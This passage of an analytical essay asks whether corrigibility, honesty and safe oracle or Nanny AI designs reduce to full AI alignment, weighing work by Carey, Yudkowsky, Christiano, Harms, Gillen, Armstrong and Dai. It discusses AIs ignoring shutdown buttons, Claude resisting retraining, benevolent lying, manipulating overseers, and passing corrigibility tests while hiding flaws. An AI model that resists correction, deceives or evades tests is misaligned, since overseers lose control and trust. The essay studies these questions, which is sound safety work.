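Defenders of value learning reply that this standard of corrigibility is too strict. They argue that an AI that knows it is uncertain about human values will welcome corrections as evidence, and will defer less only as it has less to learn from people. They add that nobody should want a superhuman AI that any toddler or dictator can redirect. This is a reasonable view of what to build, but it changes the subproblem. An AI that accepts correction when the evidence persuades it may still refuse when it disagrees, and overseers most need a shutdown button when the AI's reasoning has gone wrong.

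*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a single programming error makes an AI disobey people. The AI chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty AI takes the risky route whatever the human tells it to do. People therefore lose 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than they can gain in all the other cases. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it, because the faulty AI expects to do better by carrying on. If engineers hard-code the response to the button, people can order the safe route and shut down any AI that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. The loss returns if the AI can take a route on which the button is not available.

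An AI with a sign error isn't fully aligned, so Carey's result does not refute the claim that full alignment brings corrigibility, but it does make the claim less useful. People want corrigibility largely to protect them if they have failed at full alignment without knowing it. A membership claim doesn't help in that case, because it applies only if they succeeded.

A value learner can also be uncertain about the wrong things. *Corrigibility* describes an AI that wants to make people happy and has narrowed the possibilities to an opiate and a stimulant. If people resist the opiate, it may switch to the stimulant, but it will not let them turn it off. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the same dispute with the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour.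 Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning, and that even one that does might not learn people's actual preferences.

Trained models provide some evidence of this conflict. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* discusses an experiment in which Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, resisted attempts to train it to behave worse. Some readers complained that alignment researchers would have raised the alarm whatever the result, since a model that did not resist would be easy to corrupt. The post replies that every new model's goals will be a mess, and that developers plan to find the failures and train them away, which works only if the model doesn't resist. Most people would approve of Claude's reluctance to become worse, so this looks like a case of good values conflicting with correction. But Claude is not fully aligned,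 and one experiment can show that such resistance is possible but not how often it happens.

### Would a fully aligned AI lie?

Similarly, an AI can have people's goals and still not be honest with them. Suppose a man about to have emergency surgery asks the hospital AI whether he will survive, and the AI puts his chances at 30%. If calm patients do better, an AI that cared only about his welfare might tell him he will be fine. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even an AI assistant that shares a human's payoffs can have an incentive to tamper with what that human observes. Lying to people for their own good would sometimes count against corrigibility too, because Soares and colleagues' definition forbids an AI to deceive or manipulate its programmers.

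People also value the truth for its own sake. An AI that fully shared their values would take this into account, along with the fact that patients who caught it in one lie would doubt everything else it told them. These considerations might make it more honest than most people. But people with good values do tell some lies that others approve of, such as lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. Full alignment guarantees honesty only if people would refuse to endorse any AI that ever lied, even to save a life. Some people might well refuse, since they can't question an AI's motives the way they can question a friend's. The definition of full alignment doesn't settle whether a fully aligned AI would always be honest, because that depends on what people would endorse.

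### Using a fully aligned AI to build a corrigible one

On the other reading of membership, a fully aligned AI may disobey orders or tell white lies, as long as people can use it to build a system that doesn't. Carey and Everitt come close to giving this reduction for corrigibility. Their formal version of corrigibility has three conditions. The AI shuts down whenever the user tells it to. It ensures that the user will ask for shutdown whenever letting it continue would do harm. And the user can expect no harm from shutting it down, which prevents the AI from making itself indispensable. This version is weaker than the definition by Soares and colleagues, since an AI could meet it while curing cancer and manipulating the user into giving it more computing power.

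Their algorithm picks the policy that does best at its task among those that meet these conditions. If any policy meets them, the result is corrigible in their sense, almost by definition. But two of the conditions refer to what is good for the user, so the algorithm needs the user's true utility function. Carey and Everitt observe that anyone who had this function could build an AI that maximises it, and would then have much less use for an AI that takes instructions. The algorithm is therefore unsatisfying as a way to achieve corrigibility. It still has the form that a proof of membership should take, because it uses the utility function, which people might get from a solution to full alignment, to solve the subproblem.

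Whether solving full alignment would also solve corrigibility depends on what counts as a solution. If people have a general method for giving an AI whatever values they can specify, they could use it to specify different values and build a corrigible AI themselves. If all they have is one fully aligned AI, its values may be spread over billions of parameters, with no utility function to copy out, and they would have to ask the AI for help. If the AI then needed many years of research to design a corrigible system, corrigibility would reduce to full alignment only in the sense that curing cancer does, since an aligned AI could research that too.

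The AI might also refuse to design a corrigible system, because such a system serves whoever controls it and a fully aligned AI could have good reasons to worry about who that would be. Suppose a government asks the hospital AI to design one for its secret police. People who later learned what the AI knew about the government's plans might be glad it refused, so refusing is compatible with full alignment. An honest system would probably be less dangerous to hand over, because it can decline to answer a question without lying.

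Under the strict standard, the AI would help only when it judged that helping was right, so it might refuse. Refusal matters less under Carlsmith's weaker standard, which requires that people can safely get their AIs to use their main beneficial capabilities. If designing other AI systems is one of these capabilities, meeting his standard ensures that people can get help with it, and membership is plausible.

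## Does an AI that safely answers any question amount to full alignment?

The term "FAI-complete" goes back at least to 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used it in an argument about oracle AI, a proposed AI that only answers questions. He modelled the term on "AI-complete", which people were already using loosely.

A footnote in *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) calls a problem "AI-complete" if an AI that could solve it could reasonably be expected to solve all the major outstanding problems in AI as well. This definition requires hardness but not membership. For example, if translating novels as well as the best human translators fits the definition, then so does the combined task of translating them that well and factoring enormous numbers quickly. Yet people could build an AI as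 intelligent as themselves and still have no fast way to factor. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes the two ideas by formalising "AI-Hard" and "AI-Complete" separately. His example of an AI-Complete problem is the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

The footnote also differs from a reduction because it is a guess about what else a successful machine could do, whereas a reduction uses only a solver's answers, regardless of how the solver works. Such guesses can be wrong. Many people once thought chess required general intelligence, but programs that could only play chess mastered it.

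### Asking for the code

Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) is a reply to people who propose building a superintelligence that answers questions instead of acting in the world. By analogy with AI-completeness, he says that an oracle must be FAI-complete if people can type in the question "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" Written out as a reduction, the argument has three steps:

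1. Ask the oracle for the code.
2. Copy out the program it returns.
3. Run the program on a suitable computer.

This argument uses the solver once. If A is full alignment and X is building the oracle, it shows that A reduces to X, so X is at least as hard as A (hardness). The extra work seems tiny, since it takes only an afternoon of typing and the cost of the computer.

However, the oracle's answer has to be correct. A solver in complexity theory gives the right answer by definition, but people build oracle AIs, and they may be wrong about whether an oracle answers correctly. If they want to check the program it gives them before running it, that checking may be most of the work of alignment.

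The oracle also has to understand the question as people mean it. "The right thing" could mean the asker's values, humanity's values, or something philosophers have yet to work out. And people have to be able to run the program with the computing power that exists.

If all of this holds, the reduction works, but mainly because X is so broad. An oracle that answers every question correctly can also say how to cure pancreatic cancer, so curing it reduces to X in the same way. The argument gives no reason to think that answering questions is especially difficult for an AI, and it does not apply to an oracle that answers only questions about chemistry.

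Membership fails if "any question" is literal. People could ask whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and Turing proved that no machine can always answer that correctly, even if alignment is solved. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post also imagines someone asking how to take over the world and getting an answer that works. A safe oracle would have to decline such questions, so it couldn't answer every question. A more sensible X is an oracle that answers what it can and declines when the answer would do serious harm. Full alignment would plausibly give people such an oracle, but the oracle needs good judgement about harm, which makes X closer to full alignment than question answering alone.

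LessWrong's entry on FAI-completeness retells the argument with the question "What should I do?" This reduction needs many calls to the oracle, because a robot asks it what to do next, follows the answer, and asks again. If the oracle is always right, the two together behave like a fully aligned AI, though perhaps a slow one. Yudkowsky asks why an oracle would need human questioners if it already knew what they should ask. In this version the oracle has to be right thousands of times in a row, often in situations its own earlier advice created, but it doesn't have to write any code.

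### Does answering questions take human values?

In most of his post, Yudkowsky argues a different point, that an AI needs goals even to answer questions. Someone who glances at her watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice herself pursuing a goal, but she relies on a brain and a watch that are both very well suited to the task. An AI that answers superhumanly difficult questions has to choose what to investigate and how to improve its own code. A search that powerful can have results its designers never considered. For example, the AI might fill the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions.

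Ordering the AI to have no effect on the world except through its answers doesn't help. A spinning hard drive exerts a gravitational pull on objects outside the room, and chaotic processes such as the weather can amplify even a shift the width of a neutron. If any such effect scores minus infinity, so does every option, and the AI has no basis for choosing between them.

This is good evidence that building an oracle requires some of what full alignment requires, such as a way to specify which effects matter. Yudkowsky claims no more than that here. He does not deny that people could build an oracle, and he calls giving it the right goal "a big nontrivial Friendly AI problem", but a nontrivial part of alignment may still be much easier than the whole.

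Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), made a stronger claim in 2012. *Oracle AI*, another LessWrong entry, summarises his taxonomy of oracles, based on a draft by Daniel Dewey. For oracles with goals, Muehlhauser lists things the goal would have to forbid, including seizing resources, tricking people into asking easy questions, and simplifying the world to make it easier to predict. He considers the list virtually endless and concludes that the goal must fully specify human values, so anyone able to write it could build a Friendly AI instead.

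That would be a reduction if the specification were complete and people could give it to another AI. But a long list of prohibitions is not a statement of everything people value. One reader offered a counterexample, an AI whose goal is to be friendly while it is in its box and to run wild if it gets out. It would be a safe oracle as long as the box held. The reader admitted that the example was ridiculous, and it assumes that someone knows how to specify "friendly". It still shows that an AI can be safe inside a box without having goals that anyone could trust outside it.

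### Muehlhauser's dilemma

Muehlhauser has a separate argument about question answerers that have no goals. If such a machine can correctly answer "What ought we to do?", it is what he calls an "advisor", and he considers advisors FAI-complete. If it can't, many of its answers will be unsafe, because whether a plan is safe depends on what people value. For example, it might recommend sterilising everyone if asked how to reduce the number of human deaths in the future, because fewer births would mean fewer deaths.

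The claim about advisors is a reduction, and the robot that keeps asking what to do next is one way to carry it out. Muehlhauser's reason for the claim is less convincing. He says an advisor needs a complete formal statement of human values, or a formal method for finding them, together with a full theory of how to act on those values. Chatbots now give people sensible advice every day, though nobody has written down any such statement. They are wrong too often to be advisors in his sense, but their example suggests that a machine could learn to advise people without a formal theory.

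Muehlhauser warns that following the recommendations of a machine that can't say what we ought to do would be dangerous, but he describes no way to turn such a machine into a fully aligned AI. Many things that have nothing to do with alignment are also dangerous to follow, such as a badly translated medical textbook.

The warning could still be a step in a proof of hardness. If every question answerer that is ignorant of human values were unsafe, then every safe one would be an advisor, and full alignment would reduce to building a safe one. The proof would need the warning to hold without exception, but Muehlhauser argues only that "many" of the answers would be unsafe. A pocket calculator is an exception, and a more useful one might be a machine that predicts how much weight a bridge design will bear and leaves engineers to decide whether to build the bridge.

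Some of his readers objected along these lines. One said that he already gets answers from tools every day and decides for himself what is safe. Governments also require tests of new drugs, and a machine without goals would have no motive to design a harmful drug that passes them. Another reader distinguished answers that are unsafe in the way any new knowledge is from answers that are unsafe because they come from an unfriendly AI. The sterilisation plan is of the first kind, and people could reject it. They might miss the flaw in a subtler plan, but they might also miss a flaw in a plan proposed by human experts.

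Muehlhauser gives a better example of how a machine without explicit goals can be dangerous. Suppose a machine predicts whether a bank will fail this month. If it announces that the bank will fail, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if it announces that the bank is sound, the bank survives. Either prediction comes true once people hear it, so a machine that searches for an accurate prediction determines whether the bank fails, without taking into account what anyone wants.

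Designers may be able to remove this danger without teaching the machine any human values. In one proposal, the "counterfactual oracle", a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system later checks the hidden answer against what happened and rewards the oracle if it was correct. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, so it has no incentive to influence its readers, and it predicts what will happen if nobody sees the prediction. But it has an incentive to be right only about questions that an automated system can score. Nobody knows how to score an answer to "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?", so Yudkowsky's reduction doesn't work with this oracle.

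### The Nanny AI

Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a completeness claim about a machine that does more than answer questions. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed a "Nanny AI", an AI somewhat more intelligent than people that would stop anyone from creating more advanced AI until people knew how to do it safely. According to LessWrong's entry, Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that this is FAI-complete because building it could require solving all the problems of building a Friendly AI. An earlier version of the entry stated this more strongly, saying that they had "noticed" it and that building a Nanny AI "would" require solving those problems.

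The weaker wording is easier to defend, but it states only a possibility. A Nanny AI that watched every laboratory in the world, decided which projects to stop and later gave up its power would need good judgement, and a bad one could be a catastrophe. As with question answerers, that is a claim about safety, and it does not show how people could turn a good Nanny AI into a fully aligned AI. They could use the time it gave them to do a century of alignment research, but that is far too much extra work to count as a reduction.

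Goertzel argued that building a Nanny AI would take less understanding than building an AI whose goals have to stay the same while it rewrites itself. If he is right, people could build a Nanny AI without solving one of the harder parts of full alignment, and Muehlhauser and Salamon would have to show that having a Nanny AI makes that part easy.

### The missing half of the definition

LessWrong's entry attributes to MIRI the claim that any safe design for a superintelligence is FAI-complete, and supports it with the examples of an oracle, a Nanny AI and a tool AI. Each argument is for hardness, since it starts from a safe design and concludes that building it would require, or provide, a solution to full alignment. But the entry defines FAI-completeness as equivalence, which also requires membership.

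The entry adds that none of this implies that an unrestricted Friendly AI is easier to create than the other designs. If the arguments had established equivalence, neither task could be harder than the other by more than the work of translating between them, and this warning would hardly be needed. Hardness alone leaves open the possibility that a safe oracle is much harder to build than a Friendly AI. Ruling that out would require showing that a solution to full alignment also provides a safe oracle, which the entry does not argue.

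### Would everyone want the same oracle?

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking Inside the Box*, doubts that a safe oracle needs the full range of human values. In a forum post from December 2011, he imagines asking Hitler and Gandhi what they would want a superintelligence to do. They give endless, conflicting lists of wishes, but they agree that an oracle should stay in its box and give accurate answers. If one specification suits both men, it can't contain the values on which they differ, so it should be simpler than a specification of everything either of them wants.

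This argument covers only values that people dispute. Hitler and Gandhi both needed oxygen, and an oracle has to take such needs into account if it might otherwise convert the atmosphere into computer parts. Such shared values may be much of what makes alignment difficult. One reader also pointed out that both men would have wanted an AI that obeyed their commands, and that this doesn't make a safe one easy to specify. The reply was that a safe obedient AI must follow the intention behind a command and extend it to unusual cases. An oracle has to interpret questions too, though a misunderstanding does less damage if someone reads the answer before acting on it.

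The agreement also covers only the oracle that each man would own. Gandhi would not have wanted Hitler's oracle to answer questions about weapons. *Re: Passive AI*, a message to SL4, an early mailing list about superhuman AI, responds to a similar worry by noting that any plan for the first general AI has to deal with who controls it. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers a different kind of AI that obeys its owners, but it is less convincing against full alignment, since a fully aligned AI could refuse to help a dictator.

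Armstrong's oracle differs from the one in Yudkowsky's argument. If Armstrong's oracle has no information about what is right, anyone who asks it for the code of an AI that always does the right thing must first explain what "right" means. People then have to specify human values themselves. Full alignment still reduces to building the oracle, but with so much extra work that the reduction gives little reason to think the oracle is hard to build.

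Armstrong sees this as an opportunity. He thinks people have little chance of solving Friendly AI before someone builds a dangerous AI, and that it is more realistic to build a safe oracle first and design a Friendly AI with its help. He argues that people are much better at correcting errors than at preventing them, so a machine that could predict how each design would go wrong would suit them well. Yudkowsky draws a pessimistic conclusion from the same reduction, and their dispute is about how much work a safe oracle would take.

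Comparisons of risk do not settle that dispute. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls oracles "strictly safer than general AIs" but warns that they could manipulate their users. Confining an AI can make it less dangerous without making its answers easier to trust, and Armstrong's plan depends on trusting them, at least when people can't check them.

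### An oracle that only proves theorems

In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky considers an oracle that people would not have to trust. In a dialogue, Alice keeps restricting her oracle to meet Bob's objections. Bob worries that it could manipulate the people who read its answers, so she limits its answers to a few bits. He replies that even a few bits of advice could steer people towards building a hostile AI. In the end, the oracle only looks for a proof of a theorem that people chose in advance, working from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. A simple program checks the proof and outputs 1 if valid and 0 if not, and thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might work, but says that the oracle is now useless.

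The checker accepts only valid proofs, whatever the AI's goals are, so people can rely on a 1, but a 0 may mean that the AI found a proof and withheld it. If people ask about 20 theorems that the AI can prove, it can choose among about a million (2²⁰) patterns of answers. That leaves it some influence, but much less than if it could write even a paragraph of advice.

Alice suggests asking the oracle about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and says it could advance mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob answers that MIRI mostly thinks up theorems rather than proving them, so the oracle would have advanced MIRI's research by perhaps a week or a month. If Alice let the oracle suggest theorems or outline a design for an AI, it would regain the power to influence people that she had taken away. Arbital's *Oracle* says in summary that its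 writers can't see how to use such a system to save the world.

Yudkowsky's one-question reduction does not work here, because the oracle doesn't accept questions in English. The nearest substitute would be to write many candidate programs and ask, for each, whether set theory proves that it always does the right thing. This might achieve full alignment if someone could express "always does the right thing" as a mathematical statement about a program and its surroundings, and if one of the candidates provably satisfied it. But writing that statement could be most of the work of solving full alignment.

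## Does corrigibility lead to full alignment, or depend on it?

Unlike an oracle, which people keep safe by letting it only answer questions, a corrigible AI can act in the world, and its safety depends on people being able to stop or change it. Some writers think people could use a corrigible AI to reach full alignment, so corrigibility suffices for it. Others think nobody can build a corrigible AI without working out what people value, so corrigibility requires full alignment, or most of it. Read strictly, both are claims of hardness. But the first is a reason to work on corrigibility before full alignment, the second is a reason to do the reverse, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

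Both arguments are about very capable AI. Anyone can switch off a kettle, but it can't help with alignment research and doesn't need to understand anyone's values.

### The basin of attraction

The best-known argument that corrigibility leads to alignment comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2017 post, also titled *Corrigibility*. In his broad sense of the word, a corrigible AI accepts shutdown, but it also keeps its overseers informed, helps them find out whether they built the right AI, and helps them clarify what they want.

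Christiano observes that an AI will usually prefer to build successors that share its own preferences. If those preferences are a distorted copy of its overseers' preferences, the successors will inherit the distortion. A corrigible AI would instead want its successors to have the overseers' preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it can predict that the overseers would want its approximation to improve. Suppose a hospital AI wrongly assumes that patients care about short waiting times above everything else. If short waits are simply its goal, it will build a faster successor with the same goal, but if it is corrigible, it will tell the doctors what it has assumed, and they can correct it. Many different starting points would then lead to the same good result, so designers only have to land somewhere within this region, which Christiano calls a "basin of attraction".

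Christiano proposes getting into the basin with an "act-based" AI, which tries to satisfy its overseers' short-term preferences. Someone who presses the off button wants the AI to turn off now, so it turns off. He thinks an AI can have a fairly crude model of people and still predict that they want the button to work and don't want to be lied to. He has less confidence in an AI that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with people, because a slight difference in those goals would make it and its overseers adversaries.

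Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, believes in the basin but doubts that act-based AI would end up there. Suppose such an AI gives happiness slightly more weight than people do. Reporting this flaw would please its overseers but would also lead to a future that looks less happy, so the flaw gives the AI a reason not to report it. Harms wants corrigibility to be the AI's only basic goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes this as an AI whose overriding objective is to empower certain people, its "principals", to guide, correct and control it. The paper presents the basin as a hypothesis that experiments should test.

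The basin argument makes two independent claims. The first is that an almost corrigible AI will become fully corrigible, and the second is that a corrigible AI will become aligned or help people build an AI that is. Only the second bears on whether full alignment (A) reduces to corrigibility (X), because a reduction starts from a finished solution of X. In the inequality c(A) ≤ c(X) + t, the first claim, if true, would lower c(X), while the second would lower t, the work of turning a solution of X into a solution of A.

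### Flaws that tests do not reveal

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen disputes the idea of a slope towards corrigibility. He compares developers to engineers who have to build a new kind of cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. They will soon find and fix the leaks. But their customer wants a ship that can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and no lake test puts that much stress on the hull. The engineers have to use theory to work out how the ocean differs from the lake, and strengthen the ship accordingly.

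The hardest test of an AI comes after it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with the engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does. An AI that behaves well mostly from habit might then examine the habit and drop it. Another might always have wanted something it never considered while it had no chance of getting it. Neither flaw would show up in early tests. The AI might not know about its flaw either, in which case it could not warn anyone, even if it were honest and cooperative.

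Suppose a new AI has 100 flaws that could make it incorrigible, and tests can reveal 90 of them (the numbers are invented). If each round of testing and repair removes half of the visible flaws, fewer than one remains after seven rounds, but all 10 hidden flaws are still there. Gillen adds that machine learning makes this worse, because the easiest repair is to train against examples of the bad behaviour, and developers can't tell whether this removes the cause or only teaches the AI to pass the test. If one repair in ten only teaches the AI to pass, the number of hidden flaws rises to about 19, even though the tests no longer reveal any.

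Gillen considers the reply that developers could keep testing the AI as it slowly becomes more capable, so that new conditions arrive gradually. He answers that by then the AI may be smart enough to recognize a corrigibility test and pass it regardless of what it wants. He concludes that this route is almost certain to fail after imagining different designs for an AI and counting the ways each could pass every test and still go wrong. He admits that a deliberate search for flaws can turn up too many implausible ones. Nobody yet has a theory of how an AI's goals change as it learns that could be used to check such guesses, as shipbuilders can check theirs against a theory of waves and steel.

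Supporters of corrigibility answer that Gillen's argument would apply to any goal people tried to give an AI, including human values, so it is no reason to choose a different goal. They also expect that an AI slightly better than people at research would help them notice such risks in time. Their first point seems logically right. If hidden flaws threaten every kind of AI equally, they aren't evidence about whether solving corrigibility would lead to full alignment.

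### Asking a corrigible AI for an aligned one

Suppose people do manage to build a highly capable corrigible AI. Harms has suggested that they could ask it to write a comprehensive guide to building an AI that is robustly aligned with human values, and then follow the guide with its help. Potham and Harms similarly hope to use corrigible models as safety researchers. As a reduction, the plan has five steps:

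1. The overseers decide that they want a fully aligned AI. (This depends on people.)
2. They ask for a way to build one, and say whose values it should have. (People, though the AI can point out ambiguities.)
3. The AI works out a method. (The AI.)
4. The overseers judge whether the method is sound and correct any misunderstandings. (People, with explanations from the AI.)
5. They build the new AI and stop supervising it. (People, with the AI's help.)

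This resembles Yudkowsky's plan of asking an oracle for the code, but a corrigible AI would do more to help people clarify their request. In an example from Potham and Harms, a principal tells the AI to maximise company profits. Before it starts, the AI asks over what period, by what methods, and whether it should flag harm to others. Such an AI would also notice that "aligned with human values" has several meanings and ask which one its overseers had in mind.

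However, it would not choose for them. Potham and Harms list situations for teaching a model which behaviour is corrigible. In one, the principal tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the AI gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. In another, the AI refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. They count both as failures of corrigibility, because the AI is pursuing something other than its principal's control. A fully aligned AI would presumably refuse to write the pamphlet.

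The plan therefore works only if the overseers want a good outcome. Harms accepts this. He imagines governments selecting perhaps five wise and stable people, and he says to discard the strategy if no such group exists. This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't refute the reduction, since a SAT solver also solves problems only if its owner chooses to use it.

Some supporters of corrigibility think that as a corrigible AI learns more about what its principal wants, it will need fewer instructions, until it is practically indistinguishable from an aligned AI. An example from Harms shows why this isn't automatic. Alice writes on her blog that ice cream cheers her up. One day she is sad and sends her AI to buy groceries, and because of a sale it has money left over. An AI with her values would buy her ice cream, but a corrigible one would not, because she hasn't asked for any.

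The supporters reply that Alice would soon give the AI broader instructions, such as "buy whatever you think I'd like", and that people with superhuman advice would eventually tell it to do whatever they want. That instruction would be a very short construction from X to A. But it works only if the AI already knows what people would endorse. Once people stop checking the AI's decisions, they also lose the protection that made a corrigible AI attractive. A critic likewise argued that the AI would take on all the problems of direct value alignment to the extent that it acted without instructions.

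### Can the AI do the philosophy?

The computer engineer Wei Dai gives a reason to doubt that a corrigible AI could write a good guide. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025), he argues that a good alignment researcher has to understand the nature of values. But philosophers haven't settled what values are, or whether there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. A competent researcher, human or AI, should therefore be uncertain about both questions. If there might be such truths, the AI can't be sure that it ought to serve people when they disagree with them.

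Dai worries that training an AI to be aligned will suppress this kind of reasoning, or teach the AI to hide its doubts. He sees a similar conflict with corrigibility. A corrigible AI would often have to accept "correction" from people who are wrong about very important things, which he thinks a philosophically capable AI would find hard to justify. If he is right, training an AI to accept correction could also damage its ability to carry out step 3. The overseers might not notice the damage in step 4, because they would be relying on the AI for the philosophy they couldn't do themselves.

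His argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can change its motives. A commenter suggested separating the two by having one system do philosophical research with no sense of itself as an agent, while others follow instructions and don't try to do philosophy. That might remove the conflict, but the overseers would then have to check the philosophical system's work, and the difficulty would return in step 4. Harms replied that such worries are why the guide is only his second choice. He would first use a corrigible AI to stop people from building dangerous AI. That would give humanity time to think but, as with the Nanny AI, buying time isn't a reduction.

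Dai had raised a related problem in 2018, in a discussion with Christiano below Stuart Armstrong's post *The limits of corrigibility*. Dai imagined an AI that openly offers to explain the arguments for and against some moral view. It is completely honest, but it gives certain types of argument too much weight and explains them so clearly that they become very convincing. The user asks many questions, gets honest answers, and ends up believing something false. A corrigible AI then defers to the user's new view, and nothing corrects either of them. The basin still exists, but the AI can move it by changing what the user believes.

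Christiano agreed that the AI should defer to the user's current views and that these views could change. He wanted the AI to influence people's values only in ways they would want, which would leave them no worse off than when they think alone. He also pointed out that schooling, jobs and the decline of religion have changed values over the last few centuries without anyone's endorsement, perhaps by more than AI will. Dai replied that small errors could snowball, and that many people have only a vague idea of how they want their values to develop, so the AI's own tendencies would determine the outcome. Christiano accepted that these problems were worth listing separately, but considered them less urgent than corrigibility. He thereby conceded that corrigibility leaves part of the strict version of full alignment unsolved, though this gap matters much less under Carlsmith's weaker standard.

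### Does an AI need human values to be corrigible?

The post they were arguing under makes the opposite sort of claim. Armstrong imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could change the will just by putting good pictures of one grandnephew on top. A better valet would bring a representative selection.

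But it isn't always clear what the selection should represent. The billionaire says that he cares only about kindness, while the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. Or perhaps he is going senile, underestimates how much he has declined, and wants to decide as he would have in his prime. To keep him "in control", the valet has to choose between the man as he is, as he was, and as he thinks he was. If he wants to give the money to a good charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good, almost any lesson will shape what he values.

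Corrigibility could be defined by a list of forbidden methods, such as lies and threats. Armstrong thinks an AI could learn such a list, but that the list would be useless against an AI able to convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation. So he would judge the AI by comparing where the person it talks to ends up with where they ideally should. To make that comparison, the AI has to do almost all the work of establishing human values. Armstrong then asks why people wouldn't simply have it maximise those values.

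He also describes strong, long-term corrigibility as a subset of the problem of learning human values, which on its own is closer to a membership claim. The case for hardness depends on the "almost all the work" claim and on the further assumption that people could use what the AI has learned to build an aligned AI.

Christiano replied that people can ask what an AI is trying to do instead of judging where it leads them. If he learned that his AI was talking to him in order to make him believe something, he would object, and a corrigible AI would change its behaviour. To continue undetected, the AI would have to invent a consistent set of lies, which is a much more obvious failure than a subtle bias. The researcher Rohin Shah made a similar point about the charities: the valet is corrigible if he steers the conversation towards administrative costs because the billionaire is frugal, but not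 if he does so because he finds those costs easier to evaluate.

Armstrong answered that an AI can mislead people without lying. If asked what it wants from the conversation, it could truthfully say that it wants to help the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities. He also thought Christiano's test didn't help much when the AI has to work out someone's preferences, as with the charities. Shah's standard covers that case, but only because almost any lesson without an ulterior motive meets it, even one that leads the billionaire to a choice he would once have hated. The looser the definition of corrigibility, the easier it is to achieve and the more work remains between it and full alignment.

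Arbital's entry on corrigibility, also titled *Corrigibility*, supports part of each position. According to the entry, it is extremely difficult to specify "deception" and "manipulation" in a way that excludes everything undesirable, especially for an AI smarter than its programmers. It therefore proposes giving the AI no incentive to deceive, since an AI that keeps searching for permitted ways to deceive people may eventually find one.

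### Some human values or all of them?

Getting informed consent requires knowing some of what a patient values, but not all of it. A surgeon can't tell a patient every fact about an operation, so she has to choose the facts that matter to him. A small risk of stiffness in one finger may matter little to most patients and a great deal to a pianist. A surgeon who doesn't know this could get the pianist's signature without his informed consent. But she doesn't need to know how he would divide an inheritance or what he thinks about animal rights. Similarly, an AI that accepts correction has to know that someone shouting "stop" probably wants it to stop, and it can know that without a theory of justice.

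Armstrong came to a view like this a year after his valet example. In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* (2019), he imagines scientists who announce an AI that has little impact on the world. Three of its four possible outputs turn on coloured lights, and nobody can remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Starting a war seems obviously the larger impact, but a utility function could treat a yellow light as the worst possible event, and by that standard the war would be the lower-impact choice. No purely formal definition of "low impact" excludes such a function, so designers have to say which changes count as important. Armstrong thinks the same is true of corrigibility.

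He also says that this task is "strictly easier" than defining a utility function for a friendly AI. People disagree strongly about morality but much less about what a corrigible or low-impact AI should do. Nearly everyone would tell a cleaning robot to avoid smashing vases and not to worry about air currents, so one description would suit people with many different values.

As with Hitler, Gandhi and their oracles, the shared values still have to be specified, and Armstrong considers that much harder than the rest of the corrigibility problem. A commenter disagreed, arguing that an AI with sensible concepts would never treat a yellow light as a catastrophe. The commenter thought informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good outcome, but not confidence that the chance of failure is below one in a billion.

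The two posts are compatible if how much of human values an AI needs depends on its task. An AI that fetches photographs needs little, but one that teaches a billionaire what to care about, or advises a government for decades, may need most of them. The argument for hardness is then strong only for corrigible AI with very wide influence. For narrower tasks, it shows only that corrigibility requires part of full alignment.

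### Knowing values without acting on them

Even if an AI had to know every human value, it would not need to have those values as its goals. A con artist may understand his victim better than her friends do, because he has to predict what will flatter her and what will make her suspicious. Similarly, Alice's AI knows that ice cream cheers her up but doesn't buy it. A corrigible AI may need a great deal of this knowledge, but it uses it to keep people in charge.

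If building a corrigible AI requires a complete model of human values, then whoever builds one has solved a large part of full alignment. They would still have to find the model inside the AI, or get the AI to write it down, and then make another AI act on it. Armstrong asks why they wouldn't just maximise those values, which assumes that these steps are easy and that the model is accurate. If the model is slightly wrong, a corrigible AI can show people its plan and hear their objections, while an AI that maximises the model has no reason to wait for them. The model might be accurate enough for an AI to recognise manipulation, but not to run hospitals unsupervised for twenty years.

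Finding such a model inside an AI is a separate problem, and solving corrigibility doesn't automatically solve it. So the argument from value-laden concepts doesn't complete the reduction, even for an AI with very wide influence.

### Simple to describe, hard to instil

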